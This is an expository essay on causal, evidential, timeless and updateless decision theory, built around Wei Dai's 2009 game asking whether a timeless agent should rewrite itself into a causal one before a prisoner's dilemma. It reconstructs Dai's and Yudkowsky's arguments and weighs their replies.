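# Should a timeless decision theorist turn itself into a causal one before a game?

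## Background: causal and timeless decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it knows what it wants but is unsure what its acts will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should maximise expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies that number by how probable the outcome would be if the agent did the act, and adds up the results. It then does the act with the highest total. Decision theorists disagree about what "how probable the outcome would be if the agent did the act" means. The rival readings nearly always recommend the same act in everyday choices, but they can recommend different acts when somebody else can predict what the agent will choose.

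Causal decision theory (CDT) takes the phrase to mean what the act would bring about, which is probably its most natural sense. A CDT agent holds fixed everything its act cannot physically influence and picks the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value.

### The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, once and out of each other's sight, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Here is one set of payoffs, with the row player's first:

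| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Play C** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Play D** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

A CDT agent reasons that its choice will not change the other player's move. Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. Then the expected payoff is 5q for C and 6q + (1 − q) = 5q + 1 for D, so defecting is better by 1 whatever q is. If the other player also runs CDT, it reasons the same way, and both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 5 each by cooperating.

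Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to his colleagues in 1969, involves one agent and an alien Predictor. The agent may take two boxes or only the second. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent chooses, the Predictor guesses the choice and fixes the contents of box B. It puts the million in if it expects the agent to take only B, and leaves B empty if it expects the agent to take both. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) asks readers to imagine that they have watched a thousand earlier rounds and that the Predictor was right every time.

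A CDT agent takes both boxes because B is already full or empty and the choice can't change that. Taking both yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if B is full, and $1,000 rather than nothing if B is empty, so the agent is $1,000 better off either way. But it goes home with $1,000, while people who took only B go home with $1,000,000.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper defended CDT against this objection in 1978. They argued that if someone predicts behaviour very well and pays richly for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich, but the rational people are not at fault.

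One could instead let the agent treat its own choice as evidence. An agent running evidential decision theory (EDT) does whatever it would be gladdest to hear that it had done, and so it takes only B. Unfortunately the same habit misfires elsewhere. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that makes its carriers prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, while the gum itself protects against abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die and 99% of abstainers. Among everyone else it's 8% and 11%. Chewing helps whichever group you are in, yet an EDT agent abstains, because a decision to chew would be bad news about its genes. (Some philosophers deny that EDT really has this consequence.)

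### How a timeless agent chooses

Yudkowsky wanted a rule under which an agent takes only box B and also chews the gum. His proposal, timeless decision theory (TDT), keeps most of causal decision theory but changes what the agent imagines itself setting.

The analysis uses causal graphs, which are diagrams with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. If you have observed everything upstream of two nodes and nothing downstream of both, the nodes should be independent, meaning that learning the value of one gives you no new information about the other.

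Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, describes two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both multiply 123 by 456. Suppose you have inspected both machines completely but haven't worked out the product yourself. By the rule, the two displays should now be independent as far as you are concerned. But if somebody tells you that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will conclude that the Venus calculator does too, even before a signal could have travelled between them.

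The 2010 paper assigns probabilities in a similar case. You hear that 678 × 987 is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a 50% chance. You also give a 50% chance to both displays showing 669,186, rather than the 25% you would give if the displays were independent. You wouldn't pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if they disagree.

Yudkowsky therefore adds the missing node to the graph, which represents the output of the computation itself and has an arrow to each display. The node stands for your ignorance of the product, which behaves in the graph just as ignorance of an ordinary common cause would. He does not claim that the number physically acts on the calculators.

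An agent's decision procedure is also a computation, and more than one machine may run it. In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent is Andy, a human mind running on a computer. The Predictor copies Andy just after 7 in the morning, runs the copy to see which boxes it takes, and fills or empties box B accordingly. The original Andy chooses at 8. Two machines are doing the same calculation, as with the calculators, so a single node is upstream of both Andys' choices.

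When a CDT agent evaluates an act, it sets that one physical act independently of its causes and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged, including the simulation. So it imagines a world in which Andy takes only B at 8 o'clock although his exact copy took both. A TDT agent instead sets the output node above both choices. If the output is "only B", the copy also took only B, and box B holds $1,000,000. If the output is "both", box B is empty. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes only B.

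In the words of the 2009 post, the agent should "choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". As a formula, it picks the act A, out of all those available, that maximises this sum over the outcomes O:

Σ Utility(O) × P( this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe )

The symbol □→ expresses a counterfactual, read as "if it were the case that this computation yields A, then O would follow". To evaluate it, the agent sets the computation's node to A and traces the arrows downwards. "This computation" is the calculation now in progress, so the formula refers to itself. Yudkowsky uses a self-reference trick from Gödel to make this legitimate. Replacing "this computation yields A" with "the agent physically does A" gives CDT again. The agent also correctly chews the gum, because no arrow runs from anyone's decision procedure back to their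 genes, so setting the node doesn't change the chance of carrying the gene.

Gary Drescher, who had worked on the same puzzles in his book *Good and Real*, worried in the comments under the post that Yudkowsky might have just written the answer he wanted into the graph instead of deriving it. He thought this would be a bigger problem when the two computations were only roughly similar. Yudkowsky himself listed related problems as unfinished. He had no general method for drawing the graph when computations are uncertainly correlated, or when one program reasons about another without simulating it exactly. The theory is clear enough for exact copies, but in 2009 it was only a sketch for less similar computations.

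### Why two timeless agents cooperate

When two TDT agents play the prisoner's dilemma, and each knows that the other runs TDT and faces the mirror image of its own problem, each agent's graph has a single node with arrows to both moves. Setting that node to C makes both players cooperate and get 5 each, while setting it to D makes both defect and get 1 each. Neither agent considers the payoff of 6 for defecting while the other cooperates, because that would require one computation to give two different answers. So both agents play C, without needing promises, enforcement or fondness for each other.

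The players' code can differ, because Yudkowsky lets two computations share a node if each possible output of one implies the matching output of the other. But this link must exist, and the agents must know about it. If a TDT agent knows that it faces a CDT agent, it knows that its opponent will defect whatever its own computation yields. It would get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects. Yudkowsky therefore claims only that TDT can get players to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma "under certain circumstances".

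### Agents that read and rewrite code

Humans mostly have to guess how other humans make decisions. But a program can share its source code, the full text of its instructions, and an opponent with enough computing power can work out from the code what the program will do, possibly without running it. In a story Yudkowsky tells, the young Gauss knew that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without doing the additions, and a clever reader of code can take similar shortcuts.

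Programs can also rewrite their own decision procedure before they act, which humans can do only to a limited degree. This ability, called self-modification, gives decision theorists a new way to test a theory. A theory is *reflectively consistent* if an agent that runs it would not choose to replace it with another.

CDT fails this test on Newcomb's problem by its own standard. Suppose a CDT agent learns about the game before the Predictor examines the agent. It could leave its code alone, or it could add an exception to take only box B in Newcomb's problem. Adding the exception now will physically *cause* the Predictor to put the million in box B. So the agent compares $1,000,000 for the rewrite with $1,000 for staying as it is, and rewrites itself using only causal reasoning.

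An agent's wish to change its decision theory doesn't always show a flaw in the theory. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that can watch your thoughts and will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, without thinking about the consequences. Any sensible agent would rewrite itself to choose that way if it could. Yudkowsky therefore claimed only that TDT is reflectively consistent on a restricted class of problems. Part of the dispute was over whether the game belongs to that class.

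Wei Dai, who found the game, had just published a theory of his own. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes an agent that knows its own source code and picks its output by the logical consequences of giving that output, without first updating its probabilities on what it has seen. This became updateless decision theory (UDT). In the developed form of the theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, where a policy is a full plan of what to do on each possible observation. In Dai's example, the agent starts with $100 and a fair coin is tossed. On heads, Omega (the stock name for the near-infallible superintelligence in these puzzles) asks the agent for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average,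 and a policy of refusing leaves it with $100. So a UDT agent pays even after seeing heads. A TDT agent updates its probabilities before choosing an act, and once it has seen heads it has nothing to gain by paying.

### The dispute

Yudkowsky posted his sketch of TDT on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, on 19 August 2009, just after Dai complained that people were wasting time guessing what the theory was. Later that day, Dai replied in the comments with a game that he said TDT clearly loses and CDT clearly wins. Yudkowsky answered, and Vladimir Nesov, who had worked on the updateless idea with Dai, joined in. Much of the discussion is people thinking aloud, and several of them remark that they lack the theory needed to settle the matter.

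The idea of an agent abandoning CDT for something like TDT was already familiar, but in Dai's case a TDT agent, the entrant, seems to do better by turning itself into a CDT agent before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Omega built the entrant's opponents, referred to here as Omega's agents. They are TDT agents who read the entrant's source code and cannot modify themselves.

Omega's agents could try to deter the entrant with the threat "play D if you self-modify", in Dai's wording. The entrant could answer that it will self-modify anyway. Since the agents cooperate with an entrant that stays timeless, the threat can only influence a player who began timeless and can still choose not to rewrite itself. A native causal agent, meaning one that ran CDT from the start, has no such choice to make, so the threat can't deter it. The entrant might therefore gain if Omega's agents couldn't tell it apart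 from a native causal agent when they read its code.

Should an entrant that starts out using timeless decision theory (TDT) turn itself into a causal decision theorist before the game? Its opponents may threaten to defect if it does, and it may declare that it will change regardless of their threats. If it should change, is that a reason to think TDT is the wrong theory?

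## The argument for becoming causal before the game

Dai presented his game as proof that TDT is not reflectively consistent. He was disputing Yudkowsky's claim in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that TDT is reflectively consistent on problems where an agent's payoff depends only on the type of decision it makes, and not otherwise on the algorithm that makes it. Newcomb's problem is like this, because the Predictor rewards anyone who takes only box B, however they reach that choice. Dai thought he had found a problem of the same kind in which a timeless agent would rather be a different kind of agent. He revised the game twice as objections came in.

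### Submitting a program

In the original version, Omega tells you that it is hosting a game for three players. It has built two of them, both TDT agents that cannot modify themselves. One wants to maximize paperclips and the other staples. You design the third player, the entrant, instead of playing yourself. You already know how Omega's agents work, so to be fair, Omega gives them your program's source code when the game starts. It then draws two of the three players at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, without telling either whom it faces. As in the earlier table, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

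The paperclips and staples make this what Dai calls a "true" prisoner's dilemma, in which the payoffs already include everything each player cares about. If the players cared a little about each other, the dilemma could disappear. The commenter RickJS worked this out for a player who values the other's payoff at 30% of its own. For this player, mutual cooperation is worth 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.5, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 6. Cooperating against a defector is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and mutual defection is worth 1.3. So it cooperates whatever the other does. But a paperclip maximiser gives no weight to staples, so if Omega's agents cooperate, they must do so because of the link between their decisions.

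Suppose you submit a CDT program. Omega's agents read the code and know that it will defect. When Omega draws one of them, its opponent is equally likely to be the other TDT agent or your program. If it plays C, the other TDT agent also plays C, because both are running the same computation, while your program plays D. Its expected payoff is

½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5

If it plays D, the other TDT agent also plays D, and your program defects as it would have anyway:

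½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

So Omega's agents cooperate, and your program gets 6 whenever Omega draws it. The agents know that your program will exploit them half the time, but they would lose even more by defecting against each other. If p is the chance of meeting the other TDT agent, cooperating is worth 5p and defecting is worth 1, so they cooperate whenever p is above one in five. Unlike them, your program knows whom it is playing, because its opponent can only be one of Omega's agents.

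If you submit a TDT program instead, all the players cooperate and yours gets 5. Submitting the CDT program therefore gets you 1 more, while Omega's agents get 2.5 less on average.

Dai pointed out that you should submit the CDT program whichever theory you follow. A CDT designer reasons that Omega's agents will read the submitted code and choose as they do because of it, so it compares 6 with 5. A TDT designer traces the consequences of its own output through the same code and gets the same two numbers. In Newcomb's problem the theories give different answers because CDT doesn't take into account the link between the choice and the prediction. Here Omega gives its agents the code on which they base their predictions, so the link is causal and CDT includes it.

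### Keeping the designer out of sight

Yudkowsky wondered how the two TDT agents came to be in the game. If submitting a CDT program is always the sensible choice, other designers should do it too, and there will be no TDT agents left to exploit. Three CDT programs would defect against each other and get 1. Dai's game avoids this because Omega builds two TDT agents regardless. This stipulation limits how widely the lesson applies, but it's legitimate in a thought experiment.

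Yudkowsky's other, more troublesome objection was that Omega's agents might have a policy of defecting whenever they read a CDT program. You only submit a CDT program because you expect them to respond by cooperating. If they would defect instead, a CDT program gets 1 and a TDT program gets 5, so you submit the TDT program. Omega's agents then get 5 rather than an average of 2.5.

Dai replied that a TDT designer then faces at least two equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which neither side gains by changing only its own choice. In one, Omega's agents cooperate with whatever program you send, so you send a CDT program. In the other, they would punish a CDT program, so you send a TDT program. He asked whether Yudkowsky could think of a way to choose between them. Yudkowsky had already described the underlying question, who acts first when timeless agents negotiate, as an open problem.

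Another commenter thought that the source code wasn't all that mattered. You chose your program based on how Omega's agents work, so the code they read already depends on an assumption about their own behaviour.

Dai therefore changed the game. Omega now builds its agents after you finish your program, and hard-codes your program's source code into them. They don't know that you exist, so they have nobody to deter, and a policy of punishing CDT programs gains them nothing. They compare 2.5 with 1 and cooperate.

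Yudkowsky answered that the TDT agents might infer your existence. Somebody presumably wrote the program they are reading, and anyone who enters a CDT program against them has an obvious motive. He called the CDT player a red herring because you decided to defect when you submitted it. He also distrusted the phrase "hard code", which he took as a warning that Dai was trying to hold something in place by force.

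Dai explained that he had meant coding the program into the agents' prior, the probabilities they start with. He said that even a TDT agent isn't "meta enough" to conclude that its own prior is wrong. But he admitted that this made the example less convincing, and he was probably right to. If the agents lose because Omega gave them a belief that rules out the true explanation of what they are reading, agents with other decision theories could lose in the same way, so the loss would be weak evidence against TDT in particular.

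### Playing in person

Dai's last version has no designer. You are the entrant, and you play for yourself in the following order:

1. The entrant may rewrite itself, and settles on the code that it will play with.
2. Omega's agents receive a copy of that code.
3. They make their moves, still without knowing whether they face the entrant or each other.
4. If Omega has drawn the entrant, it learns its opponent's move and then makes its own.

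Now Omega's agents don't need any peculiar beliefs, and there is nobody behind the program for them to discover. If the code is CDT, they know the entrant will defect in the last step, because it will see their move and can no longer affect it. Omega's agents again compare 2.5 with 1 and cooperate, so the entrant gets 6.

An entrant that begins as a TDT agent can rewrite itself before Omega's agents read its code. If its computation outputs "become causal", the arrows in its causal graph run to the entrant's new code, then to what Omega's agents read, then to their cooperation and finally to the entrant's defection, for a payoff of 6. If the output is "stay timeless", everyone cooperates and the entrant gets 5. If Dai has drawn these arrows correctly, a TDT agent that follows its own rule will replace that rule, which means TDT is not reflectively consistent.

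Dai stipulated from the start that Omega's agents can't self-modify. They run the same theory as the entrant, but they never face the choice of whether to rewrite themselves, so the entrant's decision to do so doesn't imply that they do too. If they did, there would be three CDT agents, all of them would defect, and the entrant would get 1.

He also said that the payoffs must be large enough. He didn't explain why, but converting could easily hurt the entrant outside this game. If it stays causal and later faces Newcomb's problem, it will take both boxes and miss the million. Unless it can change back after Dai's game, the extra point there has to be worth more to it than what it expects to lose this way.

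Omega's agents could still threaten to defect if the entrant rewrites itself, and the entrant could vow to rewrite itself anyway. Dai thought the vow would be highly credible, and the threat not very credible, if everyone knew that Omega mostly picks CDT agents for the game.

### Why the entrant can't simply defect

If the entrant wants to defect, why doesn't it keep its TDT code and play D? It would save itself the trouble of rewriting, and it could still take only box B the next time it met Newcomb's problem. But the payoffs are different:

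| What the entrant does | Omega's agents play | Entrant gets | Omega's agents get on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays timeless and plays C | C | 5 | 5 |
| Stays timeless and plays D | D | 1 | 1 |
| Becomes causal and plays D | C | 6 | 2.5 |

When the entrant stays timeless, Omega's agents read a program that reasons as they do. If that reasoning leads the entrant to choose D, the agents choose D too, and everybody gets 1. The entrant cannot reason as the agents do and be the only one to choose differently.

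Omega's agents can predict a CDT program just as accurately, and they know that it will defect, but their own moves are no longer correlated with its move. They cooperate because their moves are correlated with each other's, which remains true whatever the entrant does. So an entrant that rewrites itself can defect without making them defect.

The middle row is the weakest part of the argument. It depends on the assumption that a TDT entrant and Omega's agents are linked closely enough to move together. This is plausible when all three choose in the same position. But in Dai's last version the entrant chooses after seeing its opponent's move, and the participants disagreed about whether the link still holds in that case.

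The argument doesn't require CDT specifically. In his first comment, Dai had the entrant switch to "some other" decision theory that plays D in this game, and a program that always plays D would do just as well. Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, made a similar point about a larger form of the game, which he credited to Dai. In this tournament, 99 agents running a logical decision theory (LDT, a later name for the family that includes TDT and UDT) and one CDT agent play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The LDT agents cooperate to avoid defecting against each other, and the CDT agent defects against all of them.

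Yudkowsky then imagines an agent running LDT-Prime, a slightly different algorithm that no longer sees its choices as matching the others'. It would do as well as the CDT agent in the tournament and better on other Newcomb-like problems. So the CDT agent's advantage comes from choosing differently from the others, and CDT is just one way to do that. This weakens Dai's case as an argument for CDT. But it does little to defend TDT, because a TDT entrant would still want to turn itself into something else, and LDT-Prime would be an even better option than CDT.

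The CDT agent may do better than the LDT agents only because it has easier opponents. In the tournament it faces 99 LDT agents, while each LDT agent faces 98 others and the CDT agent. Yudkowsky removes this difference by asking how each kind of agent would do against the same 98 LDT agents. With Dai's payoffs, an LDT agent would get 98 × 5 = 490 and a CDT agent would get 98 × 6 = 588. Dai's three-player game already makes this kind of comparison, since he puts first a CDT entrant and then a TDT entrant against the same two opponents.

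Jaime Sevilla Molina, in a comment on Yudkowsky's article, denied that LDT loses. He took payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the other. An LDT agent that always cooperates then gets about 198 in the tournament, he argued, while a CDT agent in its place would defect every time and get about 100. But he got 100 by assuming that everyone else would defect too. If you replace only one of the 99 LDT agents with a CDT agent, the other 98 will go on cooperating, and the new agent gets 98 × 3 from them and 1 from the other CDT agent, for a total of 295. So LDT loses if you imagine replacing one agent but not if you imagine replacing the whole group, and the first comparison is the relevant one for an entrant deciding what to do about its own code.

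### Looking like a player who was always causal

Yudkowsky did not see what the rewriting added. Dai answered that the entrant rewrites itself to become indistinguishable from players who started as CDT agents, so that Omega's agents can't base their moves on what type of player it is.

This works because Omega's agents see only the code that the entrant will play with, after any rewriting. If the entrant had kept its old code and merely planned to defect, they could have worked out the plan from the code. After a complete rewrite, they see an ordinary CDT program. A native causal agent would have exactly the same code, so they have to treat the two alike and can't punish only the one that converted.

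Punishing both would still not deter native causal agents. The commenter cousin_it illustrated this with two parallel universes, each with a large population of TDT agents and a newborn child who looks like everyone else. The child in one universe, Alice, runs TDT, while the child in the other, Bob, runs CDT because of a random mutation. Both grow up and play many prisoner's dilemmas with neighbours who can't tell what kind of agent they are facing, and Bob seems likely to have a much happier life. The mutation would have happened whatever policy the neighbours adopted towards CDT agents. Cousin_it asked what would then stop evolution from producing more and more Bobs.

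Bob's neighbours can't see his code, while Omega's agents can read the entrant's code but not its history. In both cases, a player with a causal program benefits because the others can't respond to the hidden information. Dai's TDT entrant becomes causal so that the others will mistake it for a player like Bob.

For this to work, the rewrite must leave no trace in the code. Some agents must also have been causal from the start, or Omega's agents must at least think that some might have been. If Omega only ever invited players who began timeless, a CDT program would be proof that its owner had converted. So the case for converting depends on which other players Omega might have invited, even though only one turns up. If Omega mostly picks CDT agents, as Dai supposes, the second condition is met.

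### "Stupid winners"

Dai also had a more general worry, because supporters of TDT had argued for it partly on the grounds that its agents end up richer. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky scolded philosophers for deciding what is reasonable by intuition instead of first looking at which agents "walk away with huge heaps of money". In Dai's game, the CDT agent gets 6, while the two TDT agents average 2.5. The CDT agent wins *because* the TDT agents understand a connection between their choices that a CDT agent would ignore.

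Dai asked why TDT leads to "stupid winners", in particular agents that seem to gain an advantage from having too little computing power to predict their opponents. He said he would feel a lot better if somebody could explain why this was a reasonable outcome. He then wondered whether he was making the same mistake as someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, watches people they consider stupid get rich by taking one, and demands an explanation.

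Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that TDT had this consequence. He said a central intuition behind the theory was that more computing power, knowledge or self-control should never harm a rational agent. If Dai is right about the game, that also casts doubt on this intuition, because an entrant that understands more about its situation does worse than one that understands less, unless it can discard that understanding in time.

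One possible defence is that the game is unfair to TDT. Dai himself had asked whether the game might fall outside the class of problems that Yudkowsky's claim covered, and Yudkowsky replied that if he wanted to defend the claim he would say yes. Omega's agents respond to how the entrant's decision depends on theirs, not directly to the decision itself, so two algorithms that make the same move can face different payoffs.

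Yudkowsky gave a more vivid example in 2016. A CDT agent and an LDT agent each come across a $20 bill. Two days earlier, Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up the bill. The LDT agent leaves the bill, while the CDT agent takes it and chides the other for refusing $20 that anyone walking past could have had. The CDT agent thinks the test is fair because Omega has already gone, but the LDT agent thinks it is rigged because the same physical act has a terrible consequence for one algorithm and none for the other. Similarly, an LDT agent in the tournament faces opponents who will mirror its choice, and a CDT agent does not.

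But Yudkowsky conceded that even the orphanage story, taken at face value, seems to refute the general claim that LDT agents end up rich on a strictly wider class of fair problems than CDT agents do. He also granted that the tournament seems in some sense a natural or realistic case where a CDT agent could do better.

The comparison with the orphanage seems a little too favorable to TDT. In that story Omega deliberately penalizes one algorithm. In Dai's game, Omega's agents care about the entrant's algorithm only as far as it affects their own supply of paperclips or staples, and the payoffs differ because the agents are simply trying to do well. Whether or not the game is fair, a TDT entrant that accepts Dai's reasoning still has to choose between 6 and 5.

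Dai pressed this point by comparing TDT with CDT. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem will change itself into something that doesn't lose there. He asked whether it isn't worse if a TDT agent won't change itself into something that wins his game. If a TDT agent converts to CDT, its theory is not reflectively consistent, but if it refuses, it gives up a point it could have had. Dai asked whether reflective consistency or winning would be better if you had to choose.

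Later in the thread, Dai explained that he was addressing people who do not yet follow TDT and suggesting that they might have reason not to adopt it. An entrant that is already causal has an easier decision than a timeless one, because it has nothing to rewrite and so doesn't have to disguise itself or make a rewrite believable. It expects 6 if it stays causal and 5 if it adopts TDT.

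## The reply that a timeless agent gains nothing by changing

When Dai argued that a TDT agent would make itself causal before his game, Yudkowsky answered that this "should never happen". He said that any reason for a TDT agent to become causal should just make it want to play D, and he thought he could replace "self-modify" with "play D" throughout Dai's argument. He admitted that it would be a problem for him if Dai could find a case where this failed without making the payoffs depend directly on the entrant's algorithm.

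### Playing D without the rewrite

Omega's agents cooperate with a CDT entrant because they know it will play D and they can't change that, so they compare 2.5 with 1. They would compare the same two numbers for any opponent that was certain to defect, including a timeless one. If this is all they consider, a timeless entrant can keep its code, play D and get 6, and it will still take only box B the next time it meets Newcomb's problem.

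Dai's argument therefore works only if a timeless entrant that plays D does badly. It might do badly because Omega's agents run the same theory, so reasoning that leads the entrant to D could lead them to D as well. But the entrant's position differs from theirs. It knows that its opponent is one of Omega's agents, while they don't know whom they face, and in Dai's last version it moves after seeing its opponent's move. Just as two copies of a chess program play different moves when one has White and the other has Black, the same decision theory could lead the entrant to defect and Omega's agents to cooperate.

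Dai raised a related doubt later in the thread, when he considered two TDT-like players who move in turn. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, he wrote, the correlation between them disappears once the second player has seen the first player's move, and he asked whether this also happens in TDT. If it does, an entrant that sees its opponent cooperate compares 6 with 5 and plays D, and it has no need to rewrite itself. (A UDT agent doesn't update on what it sees, so for that agent the correlation would survive.)

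Dai's answer to the substitution was that Omega's agents read the entrant's code. They could make a policy of defecting against timeless code that plays D, but they can't tell a converted entrant from a native causal agent. So the value of converting depends on how Omega's agents treat each kind of defector:

| Policy of Omega's agents | Entrant stays timeless, plays C | Entrant stays timeless, plays D | Entrant becomes causal, plays D |
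|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with both kinds of defector | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Defect only against timeless defectors | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Defect against both kinds | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Yudkowsky is right about the top and bottom rows, where a timeless entrant can always do at least as well as one that converts. Dai's argument depends on the policy in the middle row. That policy isn't strange, since punishment might deter a timeless entrant and can't deter a native causal one, but Dai has to argue for it.

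Yudkowsky thought his substitution also dealt with the agents' threat. "Play D if you self-modify" seemed to him the same idea as "play D if you play D". I don't think they are quite the same, because Omega's agents can't see the entrant's history. To carry out the first threat, they must defect against every causal program, including ones that were causal from the start, but they can carry out the second against timeless players alone.

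He also expected the substitution to work for the more general reason that a timeless theory should give the same answer at different times. But he already knew of a case where TDT didn't. Some weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had posed the coin-toss problem with larger sums, where a policy of paying looks worthwhile before the toss but paying looks pointless once the coin has landed heads. He wrote that an agent expecting many such problems would rewrite itself to pay, and that he had no general theory under which an agent would pay without rewriting itself.

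For this reason, Nesov said he didn't want to become a TDT agent. He thought the argument that leads CDT agents to rewrite themselves into TDT agents could also lead TDT agents to rewrite themselves into something more like UDT agents. That change is away from causal decision theory, so it doesn't support becoming causal. But it means a TDT agent can sometimes have a reason to change its code that isn't also a reason to act differently with the code it has.

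### The person behind the program

In the versions where somebody submits a program, Yudkowsky called the CDT player a "red herring". He said that showing Omega's agents a CDT program is much like telling them that one of their possible opponents will defect no matter what. The person who submitted the program decided to defect after thinking about how the agents would respond.

Suppose a landlord sends a clerk to collect the rent, with orders never to lower it. The tenant can't bargain with the clerk, but can still ask why the landlord gave those orders, and whether the landlord would have given them if the tenant were known to move out in response. Yudkowsky wanted Omega's agents to see the CDT program as the clerk and the person who submitted it as the landlord.

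The reply makes a good point about who is making the decision, but it doesn't give Omega's agents a reason to defect. Even if one of them works out exactly who sent the program and why, the program will still play D, and the agent will still get 2.5 on average for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The discovery matters only if the agents have a policy of retaliating against such programs and the sender takes that policy into account when choosing what to send.

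The reply also requires a sender who chose the agent's code with the other players' response in mind. Cousin_it's Bob runs CDT because of a random mutation, so his neighbours wouldn't find such a sender by reasoning about the origin of his code. In Dai's last version, where the entrant plays for itself, the answer depends on the entrant's history, because a converted entrant wrote its own CDT code and chose it for its effect on Omega's agents, while a native causal agent did not.

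### A piece of cardboard marked "D"

Yudkowsky also suspected that Dai was trying to turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma in which you have some chance of playing against a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. A population of TDT agents may still cooperate if that chance is low enough. With Dai's payoffs, they would cooperate unless cards made up more than four-fifths of their possible opponents. A card then gets 6 in each game against a TDT agent, but Yudkowsky didn't think this made the card smarter or more rational than the agents.

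He saw that he had to be careful with this argument, because he had criticised CDT for losing money on Newcomb's problem. A piece of cardboard marked "only take box B" would win the million there, and he accepted that on this problem it is smarter than a CDT agent. "But who writes that piece of cardboard, rather than a different one?" he asked. A card does well only on the problems it happens to suit. If a card marked D meets a single TDT agent that knows what it is facing, both defect and the card gets 1, whereas a TDT agent in its place would have got 5. Anyone picking the right card for each problem would have to work out which output gives the best result, and would need a decision theory to do so.

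A card that nobody wrote has one advantage, which is that its move doesn't depend on anyone's policy, so the other players have to take it as given. Yudkowsky described this as going *logically first*. But the card can't adapt to anything more complicated. He thought a true CDT agent was in a similar position, since it also goes logically first but loses on Newcomb's problem.

An entrant that decides to become causal wants this advantage too. But it picks the D card because it expects TDT agents to cooperate in response, so its choice depends on what it thinks their policy is. Yudkowsky found it questionable to then treat the result as just a piece of cardboard. He said Dai was "begging the question" by assuming that the choice of CDT comes logically first, which is what Dai needed to show.

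Yudkowsky's claim that reasoning about how the TDT agents will respond "makes you TDT" seems wrong to me. Omega's agents physically receive the entrant's code before they move, so a CDT agent would also reason about their response, as Dai had pointed out about the original version. Yudkowsky's complaint about order is stronger. Dai lets the entrant choose its code on the assumption that Omega's agents will cooperate with causal programs. You could equally let the agents choose their policy on the assumption that the entrant will avoid whatever they punish, and then the entrant stays timeless. When each side can predict the other, the physical order of events doesn't settle which assumption is right.

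The charge also applies only to entrants that choose to be causal. An agent that was causal from the start didn't pick CDT to influence anybody, so it is about as close as an agent can be to the card without an author. For someone who doesn't yet follow TDT, the charge is therefore a weaker objection to Dai's argument.

### Problems that pay by decision

Yudkowsky had claimed only that TDT is reflectively consistent on a certain class of problems, so Dai's game can refute the claim only if it belongs to that class. In his 2010 paper, he classifies problems by what their outcomes depend on. In an *action-determined* problem, such as choosing between two meals at known prices, the agent affects the outcome only through its physical actions. In a *decision-determined* problem, such as Newcomb's problem, the outcome may also depend on others' predictions of the agent's decision, but not on how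 the agent reaches that decision.

The superintelligence that demands a choice by alphabetical order is outside both classes. Two people could pick the same box, and one would lose a daughter because they had thought about the consequences. The paper also describes a Predictor who hates one type of agent, called Q-agents. If the Predictor penalises them just for being Q-agents, they will do badly however well they choose.

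Parfit's Hitchhiker is a less clear case. An agent is dying in the desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at reading faces offers it a ride to town for $100, payable on arrival. A selfish CDT agent knows it will have no reason to pay once it gets there. The driver sees this in its face and leaves it to die. Yudkowsky doesn't count this as a purely decision-determined problem. The driver goes by what the agent sincerely expects to do, and an agent that would in fact pay might not realise it yet.

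A problem is decision-determined if each decision yields the same payoff whichever algorithm makes it. In the middle row of the table above, a causal entrant who plays D in Dai's game gets 6 and a timeless one gets 1, so the game is not decision-determined. In the other two rows it is, but a timeless entrant has no reason to convert. None of the three rows therefore contradicts Yudkowsky's claim about reflective consistency.

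Yudkowsky had described almost the same limit in his earlier list of unsolved problems. He wrote that TDT only works when you can treat the other agents' decisions as functions of one argument, your own choice. The description of Newcomb's problem gives you this function, and in a prisoner's dilemma between two TDT agents you get it from symmetry, because each can expect the other to make the same choice.

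But suppose the other player wants to exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally, and will cooperate only if you would cooperate if and only if it does. Its move now depends on how your move depends on its move. You set the same condition for it, so you need to know how its dependence on you depends on your dependence on it, and so on without end. Two players in symmetric positions can stop this regress by assuming that they will reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky didn't know how to stop it in general, and Omega's agents and the entrant aren't in symmetric positions.

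I think this is his best defence of what he had actually claimed, but it leaves TDT with a guarantee that covers fewer games than its supporters might have hoped. Dai's game falls outside the class because of players who are themselves TDT agents and are only trying to do well. So the guarantee holds for TDT agents that face accurate predictors or copies of themselves, but it can fail when they play in a mix of TDT agents and other kinds of agents.

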